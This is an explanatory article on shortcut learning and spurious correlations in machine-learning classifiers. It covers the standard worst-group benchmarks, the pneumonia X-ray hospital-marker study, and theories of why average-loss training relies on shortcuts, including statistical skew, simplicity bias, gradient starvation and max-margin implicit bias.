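# Spurious correlations and shortcut learning: why models trained on average loss fail minority groups

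## Shortcuts, groups and the average loss

In machine learning, a shortcut is a prediction rule that relies on a property of the input that goes with the right answer in most of the training data, but not reliably outside it. The term mostly appears in classification, where a model assigns each input, such as a photograph, a sentence or an X-ray, one of a fixed set of labels. A classifier that uses a shortcut tends to score well on average because the shortcut usually works. Its mistakes are concentrated in cases where the shortcut points to the wrong label, and these cases usually share a feature, such as an unusual background or the sex of the person pictured.

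The usual example is a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Ducks and gulls mostly appear in front of water and woodland birds in front of trees, so the background alone is a good predictor of the label. A network trained on these photographs can learn to rely on the background and classify a duck in a forest as a landbird. Its builders wanted it to use the bird's bill, feet and outline, but the labels don't specify which features to use, and either the bird or the background is enough to label most of the photographs correctly.

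### Pneumonia detectors and hospital markers

Something similar happened with real medical images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained convolutional neural networks, a standard kind of image model, to detect pneumonia. The diagnosis was far more common in the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (34.2%) than in those from the National Institutes of Health, or NIH (1.2%), and the Indiana University network (1.0%).

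The researchers scored their networks by AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached 0.931 on new images pooled from the same two hospitals. The same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It scored 0.815 on images from Indiana, which it had never seen. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate gets 0.861 on the pooled images, so a model could get a large part of the pooled score just by recognising the hospital.

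Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital system, and it was right on 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Heatmaps of this network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. They do not show that the pneumonia detector used the token, though later accounts often say it did, including *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) and *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). The second network could also identify the hospital without the token. In a sample of NIH images, about 36 of the 49 regions of an average image were each enough to identify the hospital with 95% certainty. Differences in equipment, processing or file compression may have been as informative as any visible marker.

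A controlled experiment in the same study gives better evidence that the pneumonia detectors relied on which hospital an image came from. The researchers built cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied the pneumonia rate at each hospital while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. Strengthening the link between hospital and disease, with a rate of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, raised the first score to 0.899 and lowered the Indiana score to 0.641. The Indiana figures are rough because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gap between the two scores in the unequal cohort is far too large to be due to chance.

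### Groups and two objectives

The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the model with the smallest average loss over the training examples. The loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. For a model $f$ and $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, the quantity to minimise is

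$$L_{\text{avg}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

This formula does not distinguish the bird from the background. To do so, researchers divide the properties of the input into two kinds. A core feature, such as the shape of the bird, has a relation to the label that holds everywhere. A spurious attribute, written $a$, such as the background or the hospital, correlates with the label in the training data but not reliably outside it. A group is the set of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. A group label is an annotation that records which group an example belongs to.

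Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set out the problem in this form. Write $L_g(f)$ for the average loss within group $g$, and $n_g$ for the number of training examples in it. The ERM objective and the worst-group objective are

$$L_{\text{avg}}(f) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(f), \qquad L_{\text{worst}}(f) = \max_{g}\, L_g(f).$$

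In the first, a group counts in proportion to its size, so a model can do badly on a small group at almost no cost. In the second, only the group with the highest loss counts, however small it is. Worst-group accuracy is the same idea with accuracy in place of loss: the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. (Training directly on the second objective is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO.)

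The maximum group loss matters for a practical reason as well as for fairness to the people or birds in the small group. A model may be used in a place where the same groups occur in different proportions, such as a nature reserve where most waterbirds are on land. Its average accuracy there is a weighted average of its group accuracies, so it can't fall below the worst-group accuracy, whatever the proportions. This guarantee depends on the distribution of examples within each group staying the same. If the waterbirds on land in the new place are also of new species, or the photographs are blurred, average accuracy can fall below the original worst-group accuracy.

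The shortcut gives the right label in the majority groups and the wrong label in the minority groups. Which property counts as core depends on the task. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, point out that for sorting the same photographs by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. They also separate correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by data collection. Waterbirds are on water more often than landbirds are, but the link between a hospital's metal token and pneumonia arises because someone pooled X-rays from hospitals with very different patients.

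### Where the terms come from

"Spurious correlation" is the older of the two names. The statistician Karl Pearson used it in 1896 for a correlation that arithmetic alone produces. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, an early textbook by G. Udny Yule, illustrates this with bone measurements. If the first two of three independent measurements are each divided by the third, the two ratios will correlate because they share a denominator. The correlation is about 0.5 if all three measurements vary equally in relation to their means. Pearson also applied the word "spurious" to mixtures. The lecture slide *Pearson's Shock* reproduces a passage about "a mixture of heterogeneous groups" that has a correlation none of the groups has by itself. The pooled X-rays fit that description closely. The identity of the hospital predicts pneumonia rather well when two hospitals are pooled, but it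 cannot predict anything within one hospital because it is the same for every patient.

Statisticians now mostly call a correlation spurious when it does not reflect causation. Machine learning has moved away from this definition. In a first round of coding, Bell and Wang found that very few of 65 papers relied on it. Researchers instead called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, could do harm, or was one a human would not use. These criteria can disagree with the causal one. For example, the height of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so their correlation is spurious by the causal definition, but brightness is still a usable predictor of the tide. Researchers who study groups mostly care whether a correlation holds up, so they would not call this one spurious.

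The term "shortcut learning" is more recent. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used it in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* to group failures previously given names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioners' faces. They define shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. In a small demonstration, they trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scored very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the positions changed, so it had learned position rather than shape.

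An ordinary test set could not have revealed this, because it comes from the same source as the training set and contains the same correlation. The star and moon pictures are an extreme case because position predicts the label perfectly in the training data. In the benchmarks for worst-group accuracy, the training data contain counterexamples, though few.

### Four standard datasets

Most experiments on the problem use some or all of four datasets. Researchers still use them. For example, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes Waterbirds as its running example. The counts below are for the training sets, and the CivilComments counts come from a simplified version of that dataset.

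| Dataset | Training examples | Label | Spurious attribute | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 photographs | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) |
| CelebA | 162,770 photographs | blond or not blond | male or female | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 sentence pairs | entailment, neutral or contradiction | negation word or none | 1,521 entailments with negation (0.7%) |
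| CivilComments | 269,038 online comments | toxic or not toxic | mention of an identity group or none | 12,731 toxic comments with no such mention (4.7%) |

Sagawa and colleagues made the artificial Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (oceans and lakes) or land backgrounds (bamboo and broadleaf forest). They put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The much-used table of counts in Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, swaps landbirds with waterbirds and land with water. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some landbirds are mislabeled as waterbirds because their species have similar names.

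A rule that uses only the background, predicting "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, which is 95%. But it gets all 240 images in the two minority groups wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. A classifier that ignored the background and misclassified 5% of the images in every group would have the same average accuracy and a worst-group accuracy of 95%. The smallest group has little effect on the average. A model that misclassified every waterbird on land and nothing else would still have an average accuracy of 98.8%.

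In the validation and test sets, unlike the training set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background in the test set. The background-only rule would get exactly half of the validation and test images right. Sagawa and colleagues balanced these sets to have enough minority images for a stable estimate. When they report average test accuracy, they weight the four groups by their shares of the training set, which brings the rule back to 95%.

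In the other three datasets, the spurious attribute is a weaker clue. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to say whether the person is blond. By the counts of Idrissi and colleagues, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond. Since most of the women are not blond either, the best guess from sex alone is "not blond" for everybody, which is right 85.1% of the time. A lake can be enough to identify a duck, but sex can only make a model less likely to answer "blond" for a man, and that bias works against the 1,387 blond men.

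MultiNLI is a test of natural language inference in which the model must decide whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Because of how crowdworkers produced the data, 76.1% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with 30.0% of the pairs without one. But only about 7% of the pairs contain one of these words, so the shortcut helps little on the great majority, and the model has to rely on other features.

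The task in CivilComments is to predict whether an online comment is toxic. The attributes record which of eight identities the comment mentions: male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim or another religion. Combining each identity with the two labels gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. The simplified version records only whether a comment mentions any of the eight, which gives four groups. Of the comments that mention an identity, 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest. A model that uses this difference will tend to flag harmless comments for mentioning, say, Muslims, and to miss toxic comments that mention none of the eight identities.

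### The result that set the problem

Sagawa and colleagues trained ordinary ERM classifiers on three of these datasets. They used ResNet-50, a common image network, for the photographs and the language model BERT for the sentence pairs. Both models were pretrained on large general datasets. They kept the usual settings and trained until the models fitted the training data almost perfectly.

| ERM, 2019 | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
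|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On a question with two possible answers, 41.1% accuracy is worse than random guessing. The Waterbirds average is only 2.3 points above what the background-only rule would score. The network had learned something about the birds, since using that rule alone would have put its worst-group accuracy close to zero, but it relied too heavily on the background. These figures are from 2019 and from one way of training, and ERM scores on the same datasets vary a good deal between papers.

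Surprisingly, training accuracy was at least 99.9% in the worst group of each of the three datasets. The networks labeled practically every exception correctly during training, then got many new exceptions of the same kind wrong. This was true even of waterbirds on land, which had only 56 training examples and so little weight in the average loss that a model could have misclassified them with little effect on it. With losses so close to zero in every group, the average and worst-group objectives are both nearly at their minimum, so neither reflects the errors on new examples.

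## Why shortcuts reduce the loss and are learned first

ERM can favour a shortcut for two reasons. In some tasks, the core feature does not fully determine the label, and using the shortcut as well gives better predictions than the core feature alone. Any procedure that minimises the average loss well will then use the shortcut. In other tasks, the core feature alone is enough, but gradient descent learns the shortcut sooner.

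### When the core feature is imperfect

Suppose a label takes two values equally often. A core feature agrees with the label 75% of the time, and the colour of the image agrees with it 90% of the time. The core feature and the colour are independent given the label, so among examples with the same label, colour carries no information about the core feature. The examples then divide as follows.

| Core feature | Colour | Share of examples |
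|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.75 × 0.90 = 67.5% |
| right | wrong | 0.75 × 0.10 = 7.5% |
| wrong | right | 0.25 × 0.90 = 22.5% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.25 × 0.10 = 2.5% |

The two features conflict in 30% of examples, and in those the core feature is right with probability 7.5/30 = 0.25. Following colour every time is therefore the best policy on average. It scores 90% overall and 0% on the examples where colour misleads. Following the core feature instead would score 75% overall and in every group.

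More data or a larger network would not help, because this rule is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other rule based on these two features has a higher average accuracy. A different mix of groups would change the best rule. If colour agreed with the label less than 75% of the time, the best predictor would follow the core feature whenever the two features conflicted, and at 50% it would give colour no weight.

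Colored MNIST, a dataset that Arjovsky and others proposed in 2019, has this structure. The task is to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using images from the MNIST collection. A random 25% of the labels are wrong, so the shape of the digit can predict at most 75% of them. Each digit is red or green, and its colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one part of the training data, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test data.

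In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) trained an ERM network on this data. Its accuracy was 91.1% on the training set and 23.7% on the test set. The same kind of network trained on grey images reached 73.0% on the test set. Colour and shape together could not give 91.1% accuracy, even in the part of the training data with the stronger correlation, so the colour-trained network must also have memorised some of the exceptions. But it failed on the test set mainly because it had learned a rule that was nearly optimal for its training distribution.

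This argument does not apply to tasks in which the core feature determines the label. In Waterbirds, the bird in the photograph determines the label, apart from some mislabeled species. A classifier that used only the bird could be right in every group and have a lower average loss than one that used the background. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, point out that much of the earlier theory assumed an imperfect core feature and so did not explain these easier tasks. The argument may still partly apply in practice, because a network has to estimate the bird's shape from pixels, and its estimate is less reliable than the shape itself. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because networks also rely on shortcuts instead of perfect features that they can demonstrably learn.

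### The first steps of gradient descent

To find out what goes wrong in easy tasks, Nagarajan and colleagues removed as many complications as they could. In their simplest example the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the core feature $x_c$ equals $y$ exactly. The spurious attribute $x_s$ equals $yB$ with probability $p$ and $-yB$ otherwise, where $B$ is the size of its signal. The model is linear:

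$$h(x) = w_c x_c + w_s x_s.$$

The margin of an example is the signed score the model gives its correct class, here $y\,h(x)$, and a negative margin means a wrong answer. The margin is $w_c + Bw_s$ in the majority groups and $w_c - Bw_s$ in the minority groups. The loss on each example is $e^{-\text{margin}}$, which behaves much like the usual logistic loss and is easier to analyze.

Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. With both weights at zero, every example has the same loss and so the same influence. The first step is then proportional to the average of $y$ times each feature:

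$$\Delta w_c \propto 1, \qquad \Delta w_s \propto pB - (1-p)B = (2p-1)B.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $B = 4$, the spurious weight moves 3.2 times as far as the core weight. If the step size is $\eta$, the margin after one step is $\eta(1 + 4 \times 3.2) = 13.8\eta$ in the majority groups and $\eta(1 - 4 \times 3.2) = -11.8\eta$ in the minority groups. The model gets every minority example wrong, even though the core feature predicts the label perfectly. Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect of unequal group sizes a statistical skew. In this example, the model misclassifies the minority groups after the first step whenever $(2p-1)B^2 > 1$. With $B = 1$, the same correlation would leave their margins slightly positive.

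The size of a feature's signal matters as well as its correlation with the label. A background or a colour can affect many more pixels in an image than a detail of shape does. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) measured this on a version of Colored MNIST, where colour accounted for 25.43% of the pixel variance and the digit's class for 16.61%.

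Later steps correct the mistake because the minority examples now have the largest losses and therefore the largest gradients. The majority and minority gradients on $w_s$ cancel when $Bw_s = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.10 for $p = 0.9$. With very small training steps, the spurious contribution never exceeds this value. The core weight keeps growing and passes 1.10 at about $t = 3.3$, where $t$ is the step size times the number of steps. From then on, the model classifies all its training examples correctly.

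Its reliance on the attribute fades very slowly after that. As the margins grow, the losses shrink, and so do the gradients. With these numbers the spurious contribution, relative to the core one, is approximately

$$\frac{Bw_s}{w_c} \approx \frac{1.10}{\ln(1+0.6t)}.$$

This ratio is 17% at $t = 1{,}000$ and still 8% at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. Halving it requires roughly squaring the training time. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, in a class of easy tasks, the ratio decays as $1/\ln t$, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger, provided that the core feature has the same distribution in majority and minority examples.

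The remaining 17% can still cause errors on new examples, even though the model classifies every training example correctly by then. For example, a waterbird on land that is half hidden by a branch might have a core signal only a tenth as strong as usual. It needs a core weight of 11 to outweigh the background, which the model reaches at about $t = 98{,}000$, some 30,000 times later than for an ordinary minority example.

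Nagarajan and colleagues also looked for this effect in real networks. They built a balanced control set from 30,000 MNIST images by making two copies of each, one with a spurious signal that matched the label and one with a signal that contradicted it. For the comparison set, they duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new information about digits and do not change which boundaries separate the classes, so the two sets differ only in how often each group contributes to the gradient. A fully connected network trained on the duplicated set was less robust to changes in the spurious signal than one trained on the control.

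The same happened when they added coloured lines to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a ResNet on it. The ResNet was not completely robust even after training on the balanced control set, so they suspected further causes specific to neural networks. They distinguish statistical skew from what they call geometric skew, which affects the max-margin solution. This solution is the separating classifier of smallest norm, which a linear model approaches if training continues indefinitely.

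### Simple features before complex ones

In the linear example both features are equally simple, since a single cut on either would separate the classes if that feature predicted the class perfectly. Real features differ in simplicity. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate along the axis in five regions, the boundary needs four pieces.

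Their first dataset had 50 coordinates, one simple and 49 of the five-region kind. Each coordinate was enough on its own to classify every example correctly. To see which ones a trained network used, Shah and colleagues randomised features in the test data. They replaced a feature's values with values drawn from other examples, which removed its relation to the label, and kept everything else the same.

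Randomising the one simple coordinate lowered the networks' accuracy to chance, while randomising all 49 complex coordinates left their accuracy unchanged and the distribution of their scores essentially the same. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and a wide network still used only the simple coordinate when there were 249 complex ones. When the simple coordinate was removed, the networks learned the complex ones from the same amount of data and reached 100% accuracy.

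In a second experiment, each image was an MNIST digit stacked on a CIFAR-10 photograph, with a zero above a car in one class and a one above a truck in the other. Four standard image networks all relied on the digit alone, and swapping the photographs had no effect on their output. The photographs were learnable too, since one of the four networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy on the car-or-truck task alone.

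These two datasets have no minority groups because the simple feature is never wrong in training, so a network that has learned it cannot improve its training accuracy. A more informative test makes the simple feature fail for some examples. Shah and colleagues did this by placing 10% of the examples at random near the boundary of the simple coordinate, which limited that coordinate to 95% accuracy. They also gave the network 49 seven-region coordinates, each 100% predictive.

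Fully connected networks of six sizes had test accuracies between 94.0% and 94.9%, which fell to about 50% when the simple coordinate was random. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this. The networks lost about five points of average accuracy by relying on the simpler feature, whereas following the shortcut was the most accurate policy in the colour example. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they also fitted most of the exceptions, but using details that did not help on new examples.

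Some theory also supports these results. Shah and colleagues analyze a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple coordinate, one three-region coordinate and many coordinates of pure noise. They prove that a fixed number of training steps is enough to make the network rely almost entirely on the simple coordinate. The weights on the three-region coordinate barely change from their starting values. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, cover a broader class of data, in which the features are independent given the label and only one of them separates the classes with a single threshold. Their theorem is about the solution that a very wide network converges to, not the order in which it learns the features.

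It is unclear how far these results apply to images of ducks and lakes. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that the spurious attributes in real data are the simple ones, but it is hard to count the linear pieces needed to recognize a bird's outline. A shortcut also doesn't have to be simpler than the other feature, because the linear example produces one even though one linear boundary is enough for each feature.

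### Gradient starvation

Neither account says much about why learning one feature should get in the way of learning another. Pezeshki and colleagues propose an answer based on the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ for an example with margin $m$. (This is the two-class form of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.) The influence of the example on the next step is proportional to the slope of this loss, which has the size

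$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

An example with a margin of 0 has an influence of 0.5, while one with a margin of 5 has an influence of 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. In Waterbirds, a network that has learned the background can give large margins to 4,555 of the 4,795 training images. Those images also show thousands of birds whose shapes the network could learn from, but they now contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The main source of information about shape is then the remaining 240 images, which a large network can memorise.

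Pezeshki and colleagues reproduced shortcut learning in a small experiment, training a network with 500 hidden units to separate two sets of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line just fitted between the classes, the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor common regularisers such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) restored the curved boundary.

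Their formal definition applies to very wide networks whose weights change so little during training that the output is effectively a linear function of them. In such a network one can break the training data down into separate features $j$, each with a strength $s_j$. The response $z_j$ is a weighted sum of the margins, with each example weighted by how much of the feature it contains, and $z_j^*$ is its value where the loss is at its minimum. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

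$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if making feature $i$ stronger would leave the trained network with a weaker response to feature $j$. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens with two features when feature 1 is the stronger and the two overlap slightly in the examples. The proof assumes two classes, a logistic loss with a little weight decay, and a degree of overlap small enough for an approximation to hold. It is a result about competition at the end of training. The story of early margins shutting off later gradients is a natural reading of it, but the theorem does not establish that timing.

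Spectral decoupling, a remedy from the same paper, doubles as a test of the explanation. It drops weight decay and penalises large outputs instead:

$$L = \sum_i \left[\ln\big(1+e^{-m_i}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2} m_i^2\right].$$

With the penalty, the loss on each example is lowest at the same margin, which is about 1.6 for $\lambda = 0.1$. Larger margins increase the loss, so a network can no longer keep reducing it by raising the margins of the majority groups. The penalty also discourages shortcuts because they make the margins unequal, raising them in the majority groups and lowering them in the minority groups. If starvation holds back the weaker features, the penalty should let a network learn them.

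Spectral decoupling raised test accuracy on Colored MNIST from 23.7% to 68.4%. Pezeshki and colleagues then tested the networks on coloured images with the digits removed. The ordinary network and the decoupled one both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour rule. On coloured images with digits, the decoupled network scored 67.2% and the ordinary one 23.9%. The decoupled network was also less confident when colour was the only cue. It had learned to use shape as well as colour, as the explanation predicts.

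Still, Colored MNIST is an odd test of starvation. With a quarter of the labels wrong, following colour is the best policy on the training distribution, and a network would do it even if no feature starved another. The decoupled network reached only 70.0% in training, well below ERM's 91.1%, so anyone choosing a method by its score on data like the training set would have rejected it. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned every method on the test environment, and they present the result as a probe of what the penalty can do.

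The experiment on CelebA is closer to the real problem. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on blond men from 40.35% with ERM to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell by three points. The experiment used a variant of the penalty that pulls the outputs towards a target other than zero, with a separate target and strength for each hair colour. Only about 15% of the people in CelebA are blond, so a target that favours the answer "blond" would help blond men even if gradient starvation had nothing to do with their errors. The result is therefore compatible with starvation but does not show that starvation caused the errors.

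### Shortcuts with a smaller head start

The three accounts overlap. For instance, duplicating majority examples makes the shortcut both more frequent and a stronger feature in the starvation theory's sense. They differ on what gives a shortcut its advantage. In the statistical skew account, the advantage comes from the shortcut's frequency and the size of its signal, while in the simplicity bias account it comes from the form of the decision boundary. The starvation theory describes the effects of a difference in strength without explaining the difference itself. All three suggest that a shortcut should do less harm if the network learns it more slowly.

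Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, tested a slower shortcut with a dataset called SpuCoSun. The task is to recognise four types of place, such as recreational or residential. The spurious attribute is a generated object that matches the type of place in 98.5% of the training images. In the fast version, the object for recreational places is a golf ball. In the slow version, it can be a golf ball, basketball or tennis ball, and a network takes longer to learn this greater variety. The images are otherwise identical.

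| ERM on SpuCoSun | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast shortcut | 96.7% | 21.9% |
| Slow shortcut | 96.0% | 29.3% |

The difference is in the expected direction but small compared with the gap of more than 66 points that remains in the slow version. Even in that version, the network learned the objects before the places. A head start of any length may therefore be enough to produce the gap, or the imbalance of the groups may cause most of it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and it has no version in which the core feature is learned first.

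Shortcuts that a network learns more slowly also cause problems for methods that look for minority examples among its early errors. While the network is still learning the shortcut, it uses the core feature for some of its early predictions, so it misclassifies fewer minority examples.

The theory and the experiments also differ in where training starts. The proofs about statistical skew, simplicity and starvation start from zero or random weights. For SpuCoSun, Joshi and colleagues started from a network already trained on a huge collection of images and captions, and most work on Waterbirds and CelebA also starts from a pretrained network. In a pretrained network, a feature's initial strength depends on what the network learned before, so a bird's outline could start out as a stronger feature than a lake.

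### Batch size as a game between examples

Li and colleagues analyse how the way gradient descent samples its data affects which feature the model relies on in the long run. They find that full-batch descent, which computes each step from the entire training set, favours the shortcut, while mini-batch descent favours the core feature. Mini-batch descent is the normal practice, and its steps are noisy because each uses only a small random subset of the data.

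One model of training uses the mathematics of evolutionary game theory, which describes how strategies spread through a population. Each training example is a player. Its strategy is the direction in which its gradient pushes the network, towards either the core feature or the shortcut, and its payoff is the drop in its own loss. More examples adopt the strategy with the higher payoff, and examples also switch strategies at random at a very low rate.

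| | Network moves towards core | Network moves towards shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Example follows core | $a$ | $-\gamma a$ |
| Example follows shortcut | $\gamma d$ | $d$ |

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two kinds of learning interfere. At the start of training, $a$ and $d$ both equal 1. Take $\gamma = 0.5$ and let $x$ be the fraction of examples that follow the core feature. In full-batch descent every example faces the same overall update, so the average payoffs are $x - 0.5(1-x)$ for core and $0.5x + (1-x)$ for shortcut. These are equal at $x = 0.75$. Below that point the shortcut has the higher payoff, and the fraction of examples following it grows. Random switches can move the population either way, but it takes many more of them to raise the fraction of core followers from 0 to 75% than to lower it from 100% to below 75%. As the rate of random switching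 goes to zero, the probability that every example follows the shortcut goes to 1.

With mini-batches, several core followers can land in the same batch by chance. Each then receives $a$, which is higher than $d$ once the network has already taken much of the available gain from the shortcut. About one batch of switches can therefore start a move to the core feature, regardless of the training set's size, while the number of switches needed for a move back grows with the training set. If the training set is large enough, all examples follow the core feature in the long-run state.

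The result needs strong assumptions:

- The network has separate groups of neurons for the core feature and the shortcut, which have already formed early in training, and connections between the groups have little effect in the long run.
- Each example has only two possible strategies. Their gradient directions are orthogonal and equally strong, and their strength and their angle to the network's update stay constant.
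- The task has two classes, and the loss is the squared error.
- For the full-batch result, the shortcut neurons must not be too far ahead of the core neurons in accumulated training. (The theorem as printed has this difference the other way round, but the proof uses this version.) For the mini-batch result, the shortcut neurons must have had enough training to make $a$ larger than $d$.

Li and colleagues found some evidence for the separate groups of neurons. In a small network trained on Colored MNIST, they refitted the last layer for each feature with a penalty that favours using few neurons. The refitted layers used three of the 32 neurons for the digit and one for the colour. This test had only two features and a small network, so it provides little evidence about a ResNet trained on photographs.

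They also compared full-batch and mini-batch gradient descent directly, on a Colored MNIST task in which the digit always determines the label and colour agrees with it 90% of the time. Both networks fitted the training data perfectly. The examples' gradients still separated by colour after full-batch training, but separated by digit class after training with batches of 128. Test accuracy was 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with mini-batches. These are average scores, because the test data had the same colour correlation as the training data. If every error fell on the 10% of images where colour misleads, accuracy on those images would be about 71% with full batches and 81% with mini-batches. Both figures could be considerably higher, and the difference between them smaller, if some errors fell on other images.

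The noisy experiment of Shah and colleagues is difficult to reconcile with a strong reading of the theory. It too had a shortcut that sometimes failed and core features that never did. The networks were trained with stochastic gradient descent, and the search over settings included batch size, but they still relied on the shortcut. This may be because the core features were much harder to learn than a digit's shape, and the game leaves out how hard a feature is to learn once its neurons exist. Li and colleagues call their model coarse-grained and have not analysed $\gamma$ in detail, although it helps determine which state prevails.

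## Why fully trained models keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions

In the previous section's linear example, the model's reliance on the shortcut fades towards zero if training goes on long enough. But the networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained in 2019 fitted at least 99.9% of the training examples in the worst group and still failed on new examples from it. Photographs contain many details peculiar to one image, such as a certain branch or ripple, which the linear example leaves out. A model can use these details to fit that image alone, so it can keep relying on the shortcut however long training continues.

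### Where gradient descent ends up

Suppose a linear model can classify every training example correctly. The logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ falls as the margin $m$ grows but never reaches zero, so no finite weights minimise it. Once all the margins are positive, doubling the weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. The predictions depend only on the direction of the weights, and Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* which direction gradient descent approaches.

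The reason is the effect behind gradient starvation: an example's influence on the next step shrinks quickly as its margin grows. An example with a margin of 10 has $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the influence of one with a margin of 20. As the weights grow, such gaps widen, until only the examples with the smallest margins affect the direction. Each step raises these margins relative to the others, and the direction settles where the smallest margin is as large as it can be for a given norm. This is the max-margin solution, which one can also write as the separating classifier of smallest norm:

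$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w \cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

Soudry and colleagues show that after $t$ steps the weights equal $\hat{w}\ln t$ plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The result holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small step size. The training loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the direction of the weights approaches its limit at the slower rate of $1/\ln t$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as increasing the norm while slowly rotating the direction.

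A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the norm of its last layer grew from 13.6 to 27.5 and its training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. Its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, so longer training improved its average accuracy, even though its validation loss more than doubled.

The theorem is about linear models, and it extends to deep networks only in special cases, such as training one layer while the pattern of active units stays fixed. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends it to linear networks of any depth and shows that it fails for losses that flatten much more slowly. The optimiser may matter too. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam had not reached the max-margin direction after two million epochs, but *Don't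 blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites later proofs that Adam has a similar tendency. For a ResNet trained for a hundred epochs, the max-margin solution is at best an indication of where training was heading.

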